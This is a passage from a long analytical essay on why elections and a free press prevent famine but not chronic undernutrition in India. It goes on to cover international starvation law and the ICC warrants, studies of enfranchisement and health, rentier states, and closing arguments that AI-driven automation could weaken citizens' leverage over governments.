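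A more serious objection is that the comparison uses two different baselines. Researchers count famine deaths against what was normal in the same country, while Dreze and Sen counted India's extra deaths against China, which had been unusually good at keeping poor people alive. India's excess would have been smaller if measured against a typical poor country. Crude death rates also depend on how old the people are. China's rate is now higher than India's because its people are much older, even though they live longer than Indians.

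The figure of 3.9 million deaths a year covers the whole gap in death rates between India and China, not just deaths from hunger. A tract from the Indian communist party CPI(ML) misdescribes it, citing Dreze and Sen as saying that nearly four million Indians a year die "from malnutrition and related problems". Much of the gap came from health care. China had more than twice as many doctors per person as India and nearly three times as many nurses, and they were spread more evenly across the countryside. China's grain output per person barely changed, from about 301 kilos a year in the mid-1950s to 305 in the mid-1970s, so more food does not explain why its people came to live so much longer.

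The comparison also cannot show that dictatorship is better at reducing ordinary deaths. Sri Lanka held elections and had a life expectancy of 70 in 1985, about the same as China's. Within India, people lived longest in Kerala, one of the poorer states. China's leaders could also withdraw health coverage they had provided, and no opposition party could campaign against the cuts. After the economic reforms of 1979, the share of rural production brigades offering cooperative health insurance fell from 90 percent to about 34 percent in eight years. Banister's estimates show infant mortality rising from 37 to 50 per 1,000 between 1978 and 1984, though they are speculative, and the one-child policy probably accounts for part of the rise.

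India's governments had not ignored deaths outside famines either. Sen noted in The New York Review of Books that life expectancy rose from 33 to 52 years in the first decades after independence. Progress was slower than in China, but no one treated this as an emergency.

### Why a steady harm attracts less pressure

Sen observed in 1987 that a few deaths from starvation make news in India at once, but endemic hunger "hardly ever" does. The death rates suggest why. In a district of 100,000 people, a death rate of 7 per 1,000 a year means about two deaths a day, and a rate of 12 means just over three. A district in famine, by the IPC's definition, has at least twenty a day. A reporter would notice twenty, but a third death, such as a child's from diarrhoea, would look ordinary, and only a statistician comparing districts would know that it was extra.

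Stunting is even harder to see. In a village where many children are short, a five-year-old who is several centimetres below the normal height doesn't stand out. The harm has no clear starting date, so there is no anniversary or deadline against which to judge that the government has failed. The national survey makes news when it is published, but five years or more can pass between rounds.

It is also unclear whom to blame for chronic hunger. Purnima Menon of the food policy institute IFPRI explains in IFPRI's *India's Growth Story Has a Child Nutrition Problem* (2026) that much of South Asia's stunting goes back to babies born too small. The remedies include better health care for mothers and better feeding of infants, and a minister can point out that he does not control all of these. Responsibility is clearer during a drought, when the collector in charge of a district decides whether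 to open relief works.

Money is also an obstacle to reducing chronic hunger. Governments can stop spending on famine relief when the rains return, but clean water, clinics and maternal care need staff and repairs every year. The improvement in children's growth will not be visible until after the next election.

Caste and class make it harder for hungry people to be heard. Hunger is most common among landless labourers, Dalits (the castes once treated as untouchable) and Adivasis (members of tribal communities), who have less access to newspapers, lawyers and officials than richer Indians. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the same people benefit from famine relief. Maharashtra's labourers were poor and mostly uneducated, yet they made the government employ millions of them. Low status probably matters more when hunger is spread out, because scattered families have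 less reason to protest together.

Some of the harm happens inside the home, where neither voters nor reporters see it. Infant girls cannot vote, and the adults who vote on their behalf may be the ones neglecting them. In 1980 India had 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had more than 101. Sen calculated that India would have had nearly 30 million more women at the African ratio. Studies in India and Bangladesh found girls more undernourished than boys in many places, though Sen warned that unequal medical care, rather than unequal food, might explain much of this.

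### Starvation deaths that the government disputes

Indian newspapers report starvation deaths, but this publicity does not always bring quick action. The political scientist Dan Banik examined the problem in *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007) by comparing two poor, drought-prone districts, Kalahandi in Orissa and Purulia in West Bengal. Kalahandi became nationally famous for starvation in the 1980s. Reporters wrote about it repeatedly, opposition politicians took up the issue and prime ministers visited, but reports of deaths continued for years. Purulia attracted much less coverage and seems to have done better at preventing starvation deaths.

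Orissa's government often answered reports of starvation by disputing the cause of death, and officials could nearly always name a disease instead of hunger. The debate then centred on medical evidence about one person rather than on why a whole village had so little to eat. Banik concluded that democracy and a free press had helped India avoid famine but had not protected it as well against smaller-scale starvation. Two districts are too few to establish how much press coverage matters in general, and Purulia's stronger village councils may account for its better record. Still, Kalahandi is evidence against the view that publicity alone will force a government to act.

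An essay in the magazines FiftyTwo and Guernica reports at least 30 suspected starvation deaths in the state of Jharkhand between 2017 and May 2020. One was an 11-year-old girl who had eaten nothing for eight days. Local authorities had cancelled her family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar, the national identity number. The state said she died of malaria. Jharkhand has a strong network of activists who investigate such cases. Most states do not, so a state with no reported starvation deaths may still have had some.

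### Two measures of attention

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg measured how much a disaster's type affects its chance of making the news. They checked whether the main American television networks covered each of about 5,000 disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. For every person killed by a volcano, nearly 39,000 would have to die in a food shortage for the two disasters to have the same chance of coverage.

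The exact ratio deserves little weight because it comes from a model that assumes each doubling of the death toll has the same effect on coverage, and applies that assumption to death tolls far higher than those of most real disasters. The ranking is more believable, and it complicates Sen's contrast between newsworthy famine and quiet hunger, because American television treated even food shortages as slow and dull. Chronic undernutrition would not count as a disaster in such data.

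Eisensee and Strömberg also showed that coverage affects relief. The American government was less likely to help when a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or other big news, though these events were unrelated to the victims' need. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. This is evidence about foreign viewers and foreign aid. Indian newspapers cover hunger at home more closely, but their space is also limited, and editors can always postpone a story about a harm that is equally bad every week.

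Voters seem to have a similar bias. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that Americans rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. Their study was not about hunger, but the same logic applies to some nutrition policies. A mother can see that her child received a meal, but not that a new drain prevented a bout of diarrhoea.

This may help to explain why elected politicians have responded to hunger mostly with free grain, which voters can see. According to the Ministry of Women and Child Development, 790.9 million people now receive it, more than half the population. The grain goes to named families every month, and personal help of this kind won votes in West Bengal. If India's wasting came mainly from a lack of cereals, such a large programme should have reduced it more than it has.

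### How hunger became a legal claim

In 2001, several Indian states were suffering from drought while the government held about 50 million tonnes of grain. The People's Union for Civil Liberties asked the Supreme Court to order the government to use the grain, arguing that the constitution's right to life included a right to food. That November the court turned the benefits of eight existing food programmes into legal entitlements and ordered the states to serve a cooked lunch in every government primary school. Many states missed the deadline, and campaigners kept up the pressure until most had complied. School meals covered about 112 million children in 2024–25.

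After the order, people could complain that a school had served no lunch, which anyone can see, whereas no parent can prove that the state made a daughter four centimetres too short. The head teacher and the district administration are responsible for the lunch and can correct the failure the next day.

Parliament extended this approach in the National Food Security Act of 2013, which entitled up to 75 percent of rural and 50 percent of urban people to cheap grain. Most receive 5 kilos per person a month, and the poorest households receive 35 kilos each. Party competition played a part. Chhattisgarh, a state governed by the opposition BJP, had passed its own food law the year before. Congress, which sponsored the national law, lost power to the BJP in 2014. Neither party wanted to take away a legal claim held by so many people, and the BJP government later made the grain free.

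How much the lawsuit and the Act improved children's health is uncertain. Stunting fell faster after 2005–06 than in the 1990s, but incomes, vaccination and sanitation were also improving, and there is no similar country without these laws to compare India with. The girl in Jharkhand died four years after the Act, when her family already had a legal right to grain. The campaign is evidence that people can turn a slow harm into a political issue, but it is weaker evidence that doing so ends the harm. It also began in a court, with unelected judges, after half a century of elections had not produced a right to grain.

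### Five conditions for feedback

The contrast between famine and chronic hunger suggests that voters, journalists and protesters can make a government stop a harm under five conditions: people can see the harm, they can blame someone for it, a remedy works quickly, the victims matter politically, and a political rival can gain by taking up the victims' cause.

| Condition | Famine after a drought | Chronic undernutrition | A school that serves no lunch |
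|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the harm | Yes, once people are starving | Mostly in surveys | Yes, the same day |
| Someone is to blame | The government that delays relief | Many agencies share the blame | The school and the district |
| A remedy works quickly | Wages and food, within weeks | Years of care and sanitation | A meal the next day |
| The victims count politically | Often, if they vote or protest | Less, because they are scattered | Parents are voters |
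| A rival can gain | Yes | Little, before the next election | Yes, at little cost |

The conditions reinforce one another. A political rival gains little from a harm that nobody can see, and protesters need someone to blame before they know where to direct their protest. Each condition can also be partly met. Bihar's drought, for instance, was visible for months before the state declared a famine.

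Earlier famines fit the list of five conditions fairly well. In southern Sudan the victims mattered little to the government in Khartoum, and in Bangladesh the government's rivals had little to gain. This is weak confirmation, because a list based on known cases will naturally fit them. The evidence does not show whether all five conditions are necessary or which matters most. Kerala's long life expectancy suggests that organised voters can sometimes win slow improvements in health without a crisis.

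Campaigners can create some of the conditions themselves, using surveys to make stunting visible and laws to establish who is responsible for providing meals. The speed of the remedy is much harder to change, because courts cannot mandate higher birth weights. An Indian state can therefore provide all the lunches and grain the law requires while a fifth of its youngest children remain dangerously thin.

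## What makes rulers answer for a famine?

Indian voters tolerate chronic hunger but would punish a government for a famine, so elections alone do not determine which harms a government must answer for. *Famine Crimes* (1997), by the British anthropologist Alex de Waal, compares India's success in preventing famine with Africa's repeated famines. De Waal, who began studying famine in western Sudan in 1985, argued that the public must first come to see famine as an intolerable political failure, and that people usually have to fight to establish this standard. He called the result an anti-famine political contract.

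In a passage Rubin quotes, de Waal wrote that such a contract begins when a popular movement puts forward a new right and forces a reluctant government to respect it. He accepted that undemocratic states may have anti-famine programmes, but he thought a contract required the people to have "some capacity to enforce the bargain". The colonial Famine Codes were a programme of this kind. They saved many lives, but they were not a contract, because Indians could not punish Bengal's government for ignoring its Code in 1943.

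### How famine became an accusation in India

Indian nationalists spent decades blaming famine on British rule. From the 1870s Dadabhai Naoroji, who later sat in the British Parliament, argued that Britain was draining India's wealth. In 1900, during the second great famine in four years, the former civil servant Romesh Chunder Dutt published open letters to the viceroy arguing that high land taxes had left farmers with no reserves. The Bengal famine greatly strengthened the accusation against British rule. *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (2018), a chapter in a history of Indian food politics, opens with verse depicting hunger as a fierce goddess who eats the unjust and destroys their rule.

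De Waal uses this history to explain why a famine would have been politically dangerous for independent India's leaders. Nationalists had told Indians that they starved because foreigners governed them, so a famine under the Congress party would have discredited the party's claim to govern. Opposition parties and newspapers could blame starvation on the government, an accusation the public already knew.

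Sen and de Waal would therefore expect different things of a country that adopts elections without such a struggle. Sen's argument implies that famine becomes politically dangerous as soon as the opposition and the press are free to criticise. De Waal thinks this may not happen, because voters may still see hunger as bad luck or a matter for charities. Niger's president won a free election in 2004, and in August 2005 he denied that the country had a famine. This fits de Waal's view better, although Niger's journalists were under pressure.

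A struggle does not explain everything about India, however. Naoroji's main subject was ordinary poverty, yet no comparable standard took hold for chronic undernutrition.

The public was also divided in its anger over the Bengal famine. *Fed by Famine* describes how the Hindu Mahasabha, a Hindu nationalist party, brought religion and caste into the politics of relief. A party that treats a famine as one community's grievance may make it harder to establish that every famine is intolerable.

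Some historians give politics less credit. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy argues that political accounts overstate the state's role, because nineteenth-century officials had too little information to respond well. Famines became rarer as statistics and science improved. *Ending Famine in India* describes how doctors, nutrition scientists, missionaries and colonial administrators looked for solutions alongside politicians. The timing partly supports this view, since famines had become rare well before Indians could vote out their rulers. But lack of knowledge does not explain why Bengal's officials left their Famine Code unused in 1943.

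### When outsiders take over relief

De Waal thought international relief could weaken an anti-famine contract or prevent one from forming. A ruler who expects foreign agencies to feed his people has less reason to keep grain reserves or open public works. If the food comes late, he can blame the donors, who answer to taxpayers in their own countries. The hungry then complain to an agency they cannot vote out. The agency needs the ruler's permission to work, so it has a reason to call the famine a natural disaster instead of accusing him of causing it.

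In *Mass Starvation*, de Waal (2018) recalls a relief worker in Sudan in 1988 who was willing to "sup with the devil" by dealing with Omar al-Bashir, then an army brigadier, to get food to displaced people in Abyei. Bashir seized power the following year.

Such cases show that aid agencies can end up helping the people responsible for a famine, but they don't show how often this weakens accountability. Donors can also strengthen it. According to Rubin, local journalists said donors had pressed Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, to allow more debate about his attempt to stay for a third term. If donors withdrew relief to make a government take responsibility, people would die. Plentiful food aid helped Malawi avoid famine in 1992, but the country did not receive such aid in 2002.

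De Waal has since moved closer to the defenders of relief. He still thinks aid can prop up the politics that cause famine, but he accepts that it greatly reduces suffering and that transforming a political system is not a relief agency's job. He also credits public health workers and aid agencies with much of the fall in deaths per famine.

### Did Malawi have a contract?

Stephen Devereux and Zoltan Tiba argue that Malawi's government and citizens had no anti-famine contract when famine came in 2002. Rubin thinks they had one and it failed. Malawi's constitution obliged the state to work for equal access to food. In talks with the World Bank and the IMF about closing inefficient state maize markets, some members of the government objected that the public would not accept it. In early 2002 the vice president spoke of babies dying on their mothers' backs in queues for maize.

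This evidence shows that politicians worried about food, but not that the public could make them provide it, since a constitutional right may be one that nobody can enforce. A stricter test is whether voters punish governments for hunger, and in Malawi the result was mixed. Muluzi's party kept the presidency in 2004, but its share of the vote fell from 52 percent to 36. The famine may not have caused this fall, because Muluzi's failed bid for a third term had split the party.

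The disagreement points to a weakness in de Waal's theory. If observers look for a contract only after a famine, they can always conclude that there was none. Sen's "functioning democracy" has the same problem, but it is easier to solve because elections and press laws leave records. A public's belief that famine is intolerable is much harder to measure in advance.

Even a genuine contract between a government and its citizens does not bind foreign donors. Devereux suggested in 2000 that ending famine would require a global contract, enforced by authorities beyond the national state. No international body can yet compel a donor to send food.

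In some countries, the contract also excludes some citizens. In his survey for the World Peace Foundation, de Waal lists southern Sudan, northern Uganda, north-eastern Nigeria and Tigray, in Ethiopia, as places where famine struck a targeted minority. Evidence of starvation will not persuade a government to act if it is starving people deliberately.

### Famine as something people do

De Waal had seen the difference between neglect and attack in Sudan. He estimated that the drought famine of 1984–85 killed 105,000 people in Darfur, where the death rate reached 40 per 1,000 a year. In 1988 militias drove southern Sudanese from their homes, confined them to camps and stopped them from gathering wild food or working for money. Railway wagons full of food aid stood a few miles away. The death rate in these camps peaked at a hundred times the worst rate in Darfur. At that rate, half the people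 in a camp would have died in about two months.

The two famines also had different political effects. In April 1985, while much of the north was short of food, protests over prices helped bring down Sudan's military ruler, Jaafar Nimeiri. The famine among southerners caused no such uprising in the capital, although Sudan had an elected government by then.

*Mass Starvation* makes deliberate harm central to the explanation of famine. De Waal argues that "to starve" should mainly mean something the powerful do to the powerless, and he treats mass starvation as a mass atrocity. The conduct he describes ranges from recklessness, when a ruler pursues a policy despite its known dangers, to genocide. His model case is the Hunger Plan of 1941, Nazi Germany's project to starve 30 million people in the western Soviet Union. He cites the historian Andrea Graziosi, who points out that scholars developed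 much famine theory, including Sen's entitlement account, before they knew much about the greatest political famines of the age.

This account fits the wars behind most of today's famines better than it fits Malawi, where nobody was trying to starve anyone. It also calls for a different remedy, because rulers who starve people outside their own political community have little to fear from their own public. Someone else has to hold them responsible, so de Waal proposed a campaign to make mass starvation a crime.

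### Starvation in international law

The law of war long allowed armies to starve civilians. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged Wilhelm von Leeb, the German field marshal whose forces had besieged Leningrad. It held that a commander could lawfully cut off a besieged city's food and drive fleeing civilians back inside. States did not agree to treaties banning the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare until 1977.

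The lawyer David Marcus proposed a broader approach in *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003). He ranked governments' responsibility for famine in four degrees, the first being the worst. The last column gives illustrative cases that are not his own, and some are open to dispute.

| Degree | What the government does | A case that arguably fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | It is too incompetent or corrupt to respond effectively | Malawi, 2002 |
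| Third | It could respond but is indifferent | Bengal, 1943 |
| Second | Its policies cause a famine, and it continues them after learning that people are starving | China, 1958–61 |
| First | It uses hunger deliberately to destroy a population | The Nazi Hunger Plan, 1941 |

Marcus wanted international law to define the first and second degrees explicitly as crimes. The second would often be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to show when the leaders learned what their policies were doing. In China, officials' false grain reports hid part of the truth from the leadership.

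The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers less than Marcus proposed. The statute makes it a war crime to intentionally use starvation of civilians as a method of warfare by depriving them of what they need to survive, including by wilfully blocking relief. The crime does not require anyone to die, so a prosecutor does not need the death counts on which a famine classification depends.

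Intention is harder to prove. A government can say that it was keeping supplies from enemy fighters, and lawyers disagree about whether leaders must have wanted civilians to starve or only known that they would. In peacetime, a prosecutor would have to use crimes against humanity such as extermination, which can include depriving people of food. But these crimes require an attack on a civilian population, and a government that merely fails to help has not carried one out.

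The Rome Statute's starvation clause at first applied only to wars between states, although most recent famines have happened during civil wars. In December 2019 the members of the International Criminal Court adopted a Swiss proposal to extend the clause to civil wars, but the change binds only members that ratify it. Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia and Yemen, which have four of the five worst hunger emergencies of 2026, do not belong to the court. The court can investigate in Darfur, in western Sudan, because the UN Security Council referred the region to it in 2005.

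The UN Security Council condemned starvation as a method of warfare in May 2018, when it unanimously passed Resolution 2417. The Council asked the Secretary-General to report quickly if a conflict threatened to cause famine, and restated that it could sanction people who obstruct aid. The resolution created no new crime or automatic penalty, and any of the five permanent members can still veto action against an ally.

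Governments also condemn starvation selectively. De Waal describes how Nikki Haley, then the American ambassador to the UN, repeatedly denounced Syria's government for starving civilians. But when she spoke about Yemen, where American allies were fighting with American weapons, she blamed the collapse of health care on "the fighting".

### The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant

On 21 November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, the court's first for starvation as a method of warfare. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men had knowingly deprived people in Gaza of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity, according to Israelinfo's *Почти невыездной премьер*, a Russian-language article on the warrants' second anniversary. The warrants also cover murder and persecution,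 but the judges rejected the prosecutor's charge of extermination.

A warrant does not establish guilt, and Israel denies committing war crimes in Gaza and says the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over it. Israel called the decision to issue the warrants an antisemitic attack on democracies defending themselves against terrorism (Schifrin, 2024, *War crimes court issues warrants for Netanyahu and former Israeli defense minister*).

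The warrants cover 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024, so they leave out the weeks in 2025 when Israel let no food into Gaza and the famine that the IPC's review committee found that August. The judges treated the war as partly a conflict between states, Israel and Palestine, so they could use the original starvation clause without the 2019 extension.

By late 2026 the warrants were still in force, but neither man had appeared in The Hague. In April 2025 the ICC's appeals judges ordered a new examination of Israel's challenge to the court's jurisdiction. Israel argued that this left the warrants without a legal basis. The judges rejected that argument and kept the warrants in place while they considered the challenge, as The New Arab's *ICC judges reject Israel's request to withdraw Netanyahu arrest warrant* reported. Just Security noted that Israel had also asked the court to disqualify the prosecutor,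 Karim Khan, for a perceived lack of impartiality and to cancel the warrants he had requested.

The court's member states removed Khan in July 2026 over sexual misconduct, which he denies. He was the first chief prosecutor to be removed, according to NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). The next step in the case against Netanyahu is to confirm the charges. Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges Against Netanyahu* (2026) reported no sign in August that Khan's deputies, who had run the office since May 2025, intended to seek confirmation.

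The United States, which is not a member either, imposed sanctions on the whole court in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, reported that American companies and individuals have six months to end their business with the court. The State Department said the delay gave member states time to make progress on American concerns, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). In November an American judge ruled that sanctions over the court violated the right to free speech. Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*, explains that this ruling protects all Americans, whereas earlier ones protected only the people who sued.

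The court has no police and relies on its member states to make arrests. The warrants restrict where Netanyahu can travel, but he can still visit the United States. In July 2026 he flew to Washington, partly to seek support for his election campaign. Justice in Conflict's *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026) traced his route over several member states. Lawyers are still debating whether those states have to act when a wanted man only passes through their airspace.

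### Can courts do what voters cannot?

A court can take up the case of people who have no vote, but it cannot easily remove the leader who harmed them. The ICC issued a warrant for al-Bashir in 2009 over crimes in Darfur and added genocide charges the next year. He still visited several of the court's member states and stayed in power until 2019, when the army removed him after months of protests that had begun over the price of bread.

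Orders to governments can fail too. In March 2024 the International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, ordered Israel to ensure that food and other aid reached Gaza, but a year later Israel halted all food deliveries.

Courts are also slow compared with a famine. The judges issued the starvation warrants more than a year after the events they cover began, but relief has to arrive within weeks. A court can therefore prevent starvation mainly by making leaders fear punishment, and this may not work on a leader with powerful allies.

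Criminal law can deal with harm caused by many people when they carry out a common plan. The judges named Netanyahu and Gallant as suspected co-perpetrators, so the prosecution would not have to show that either man personally turned back a truck. Without such a plan, it is much harder to hold anyone criminally responsible for a famine. In Malawi, officials, foreign lenders and forecasters together made the famine worse, but a prosecutor could charge only the officials, and only with corruption.

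Voters can remove a government for carelessness without proving what it knew or intended. The ICC can prosecute a leader whose victims had no vote, but only if he meant them harm. People who have no vote and whose government merely neglects them, as in Marcus's third and fourth degrees, cannot rely on either elections or the ICC.

Courts may help hungry people more when they do not have to find anyone guilty. India's Supreme Court ordered school lunches in 2001 without asking who had caused children's hunger. Few international courts could expect governments to obey such an order, especially governments at war.

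De Waal expected more from the public than from judges. He thought a treaty against starvation would be useful mainly as a cause for campaigners to rally around, and the quickest way to stop famine was well-directed outrage. People without a vote would then depend on the anger of people who have one, as Bengalis depended on British newspaper readers in 1943.

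## Do votes protect people whose labour and taxes the state does not need?

Most famine victims are farm labourers, herders or people with hardly any land. They pay little tax, and in a drought they may find no one to hire them for months. A government could let many of them die without losing much revenue. If governments in India saved such people anyway, the vote may be the reason. Another possible reason is economic leverage, the power a group has because the state or the economy needs its labour, taxes or military service.

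| Group | Could they vote against the government? | Did the state or the economy need them? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcutta's war workers, 1943 | Not effectively | Yes | Employers and officials guaranteed their food |
| Bengal's farm labourers, 1943 | Not effectively | Less | They died in huge numbers |
| Bangladesh's villagers, 1974 | Yes, but not for years | Less than townspeople | They got small rations |
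| Maharashtra's labourers, 1972–73 | Yes | Little during the drought | Millions got relief work |

Calcutta's workers had economic leverage but no useful vote, and they were fed. Votes may have helped most of Maharashtra's labourers survive when their leverage was at its lowest, but the labourers also protested, and farmers would need them again after the rains. Four cases that differ in so many ways cannot show whether votes or leverage protected people. A better test would look at people who gained an effective vote while their place in the economy stayed the same.

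### Voting machines in Brazil

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a name or number on a ballot that had only written instructions. Nearly a quarter of adults could not read or write a simple note, and a quarter or more of the votes were blank or invalid. The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad. It displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed an invalid number.

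Brazil's electoral authority had too few electronic voting machines for the 1998 election, so it sent them only to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara 2015) compares municipalities just above and just below that cutoff, which were alike in income, schooling and population. The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, from 78 to 90 percent. Turnout did not change, so the extra valid votes came from people who would have gone to the polls anyway but whose votes would not have counted. The gain was about 15 points in municipalities with more illiteracy and 9 in those with less. Municipalities above and below the cutoff showed no such gap in valid votes in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

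To find out whether this changed policy, Fujiwara compared whole states. Suppose 70 percent of one state's voters lived in municipalities above the line, and 30 percent of another's. The first state got most of its new effective voters in 1998, and the second got most in 2002. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care, while richer ones often pay for private treatment. If the new voters mattered, health spending should therefore have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and in the second after 2002, which is the pattern Fujiwara found.

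Making about a tenth of the electorate's votes count raised state health spending by an estimated 34 percent over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the share with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies born under 2.5 kilos fell by half a percentage point, a relative drop of about 7 percent. There was no such change among better-educated mothers.

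Voting machines do not change what anyone earns or pays in tax, so this is good evidence that votes have an effect of their own. The reason for the effect is less certain. *Winners and Losers of the Ballot* found that the machines also moved votes towards candidates with a real chance of winning, perhaps because those candidates were better at telling supporters which number to type. Some of the extra spending could therefore reflect a change in who won. Brazil also has only 27 states, and Fujiwara describes the wider evidence on democracy and redistribution as mixed.

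### Women's votes and children's lives

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, when a constitutional amendment extended it to the states that still refused. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an early draft of the research, tested whether each state's child mortality changed abruptly when its law changed. The published version, *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, estimates that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, which amounts to about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

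The decline was in deaths from infections such as diphtheria and diarrhoea, which better hygiene can prevent. Governments had begun to spend more on public health, including door-to-door campaigns that taught families to wash their hands and boil milk. Local spending on public health rose by about 35 percent, according to *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world*. Miller's draft gave a rise of roughly 20 percent for state and local spending combined.

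Miller found no unusual change in child deaths just before the suffrage laws, and the effect was no different in states that had suffrage imposed on them. This is evidence against the possibility that states chose to let women vote because they already cared more about children. The draft attributes nearly a tenth of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930 to women's suffrage, so most of the fall had other causes. Anderson, Charles and Rees, in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, concluded that cleaner water explains little of the fall in urban deaths and suggested better food and living conditions as causes instead. They did not test the effect of hygiene campaigns, but their result is a reason not to credit public health spending too readily.

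The children who survived had no votes and little economic power, but they benefited because voters cared about them. Congress seems to have acted partly out of fear when it passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded care for mothers and infants, in 1921, before anyone knew how women would vote. A historian whom Miller quotes wrote that politicians feared "being punished at the polls". Congress let the programme lapse in 1929, although women still had the vote, and Morgan-Collins (2018) mentions that some of suffrage's early success in raising public spending was later reversed.

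### Where the vote comes from

These studies show what happens after people get the vote, but leverage may still explain why they get it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in many countries extended the vote because they feared revolution. An elite could promise the poor money instead, but that promise is hard to believe because the elite could break it once the threat of revolution had passed.

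Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt in only one year out of ten. The elite may promise them 100 a year during a threat, but it pays only when it fears a revolt. The poor will get 100 that year and about 10 a year on average after that. If the poor can vote, they can elect a government that pays them every year.

The theory also explains how people can lose the vote. In a simplified version, an elite that cares only about its own wealth tolerates elections as long as

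R < C

where R is what elected governments cost it, mainly in taxes, and C is what it would lose by overthrowing them. Strikes, mutinies and unpaid taxes all raise C. People whom the state needs can therefore protect elections even in years when they have no reason to strike.

Leverage may also have helped American women win the vote, although they did not need to threaten a revolution. Braun and Kvasnicka (2009), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, found that states where women were scarce gave them the vote much earlier. Enfranchising a small number of women took less power away from male voters, and scarcity may also have strengthened women's bargaining position. Arnsbarger (2023) points out that fifteen states extended full or presidential voting rights to women between 1917 and 1919, when the First World War had brought many women into factories. The timing suggests that war work may have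 helped, though campaigners had been working for the vote for decades.

India fits this pattern less well. Its constitution gave every adult the vote in 1950, when most Indians were poor villagers who paid little direct tax. The independence movement had shown that these villagers could make the country hard to govern, but its leaders had also promised them political equality.

### States that live on oil

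Oil-rich governments are the closest existing example of states that do not need their people's taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on income from a resource rather than on taxes. Such a government gains little from building schools, since its revenue does not depend on what its citizens produce.

Some rentier states still look after their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Neither country's people could vote their ruler out. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers such as Oman's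 sultan spent money on welfare because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

Norway is the best evidence that votes can protect people whose labour and taxes the state does not need. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a public fund. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that well-established elections can survive the arrival of a large source of income that needs few workers.

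But Norway still needs its people, because oil provides only about 30 percent of the government's revenue and most of the rest depends on Norwegians working and spending. Kuwait needs its people's taxes less, because oil pays for most of its government. Its elected parliament has long had real powers, but its emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Kuwaitis kept their subsidies and public jobs, but lost the parliament through which they could defend them.

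Researchers dispute whether oil damages democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that earlier researchers had mistaken lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil. They followed countries over many decades and found that those that came to rely more on resources did not generally become more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that an effect does appear after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, rulers who can collect this income without anyone's cooperation endanger democracy more than the oil itself does.

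### If AI does the work

Artificial intelligence (AI) could remove the need for workers across a whole economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people influence their governments in two ways. One is deliberate, through voting and protest. The other is the state's need for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second may matter more, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

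They describe three changes. If AI produces most of a country's wealth, the government can fund itself by taxing that wealth and has less reason to invest in people. If machines replace police and soldiers, nobody is left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. And if AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them. Each company or ministry replaces people because its competitors are doing so, so this can happen without any AI system seizing power. Elections "might persist formally" while deciding less and less.

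Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, because it makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Someone who lives on a government payment can't strike or stop paying tax in protest, as a worker can, and the government can threaten to stop the payment.

Drago and Laine call a similar danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. They think powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can affect who stays in power. AI would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools, because educated workers would no longer bring in revenue. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*,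 an earlier essay that became part of the series, stresses that the worry goes beyond inequality, because even a rich society could lose its reasons to care about people in general.

They expect the curse to be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and a state that sells it still needs people to drill, keep accounts and serve in the army. They also doubt that the threat of revolt, which may have helped Omanis, would work against a government with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones.

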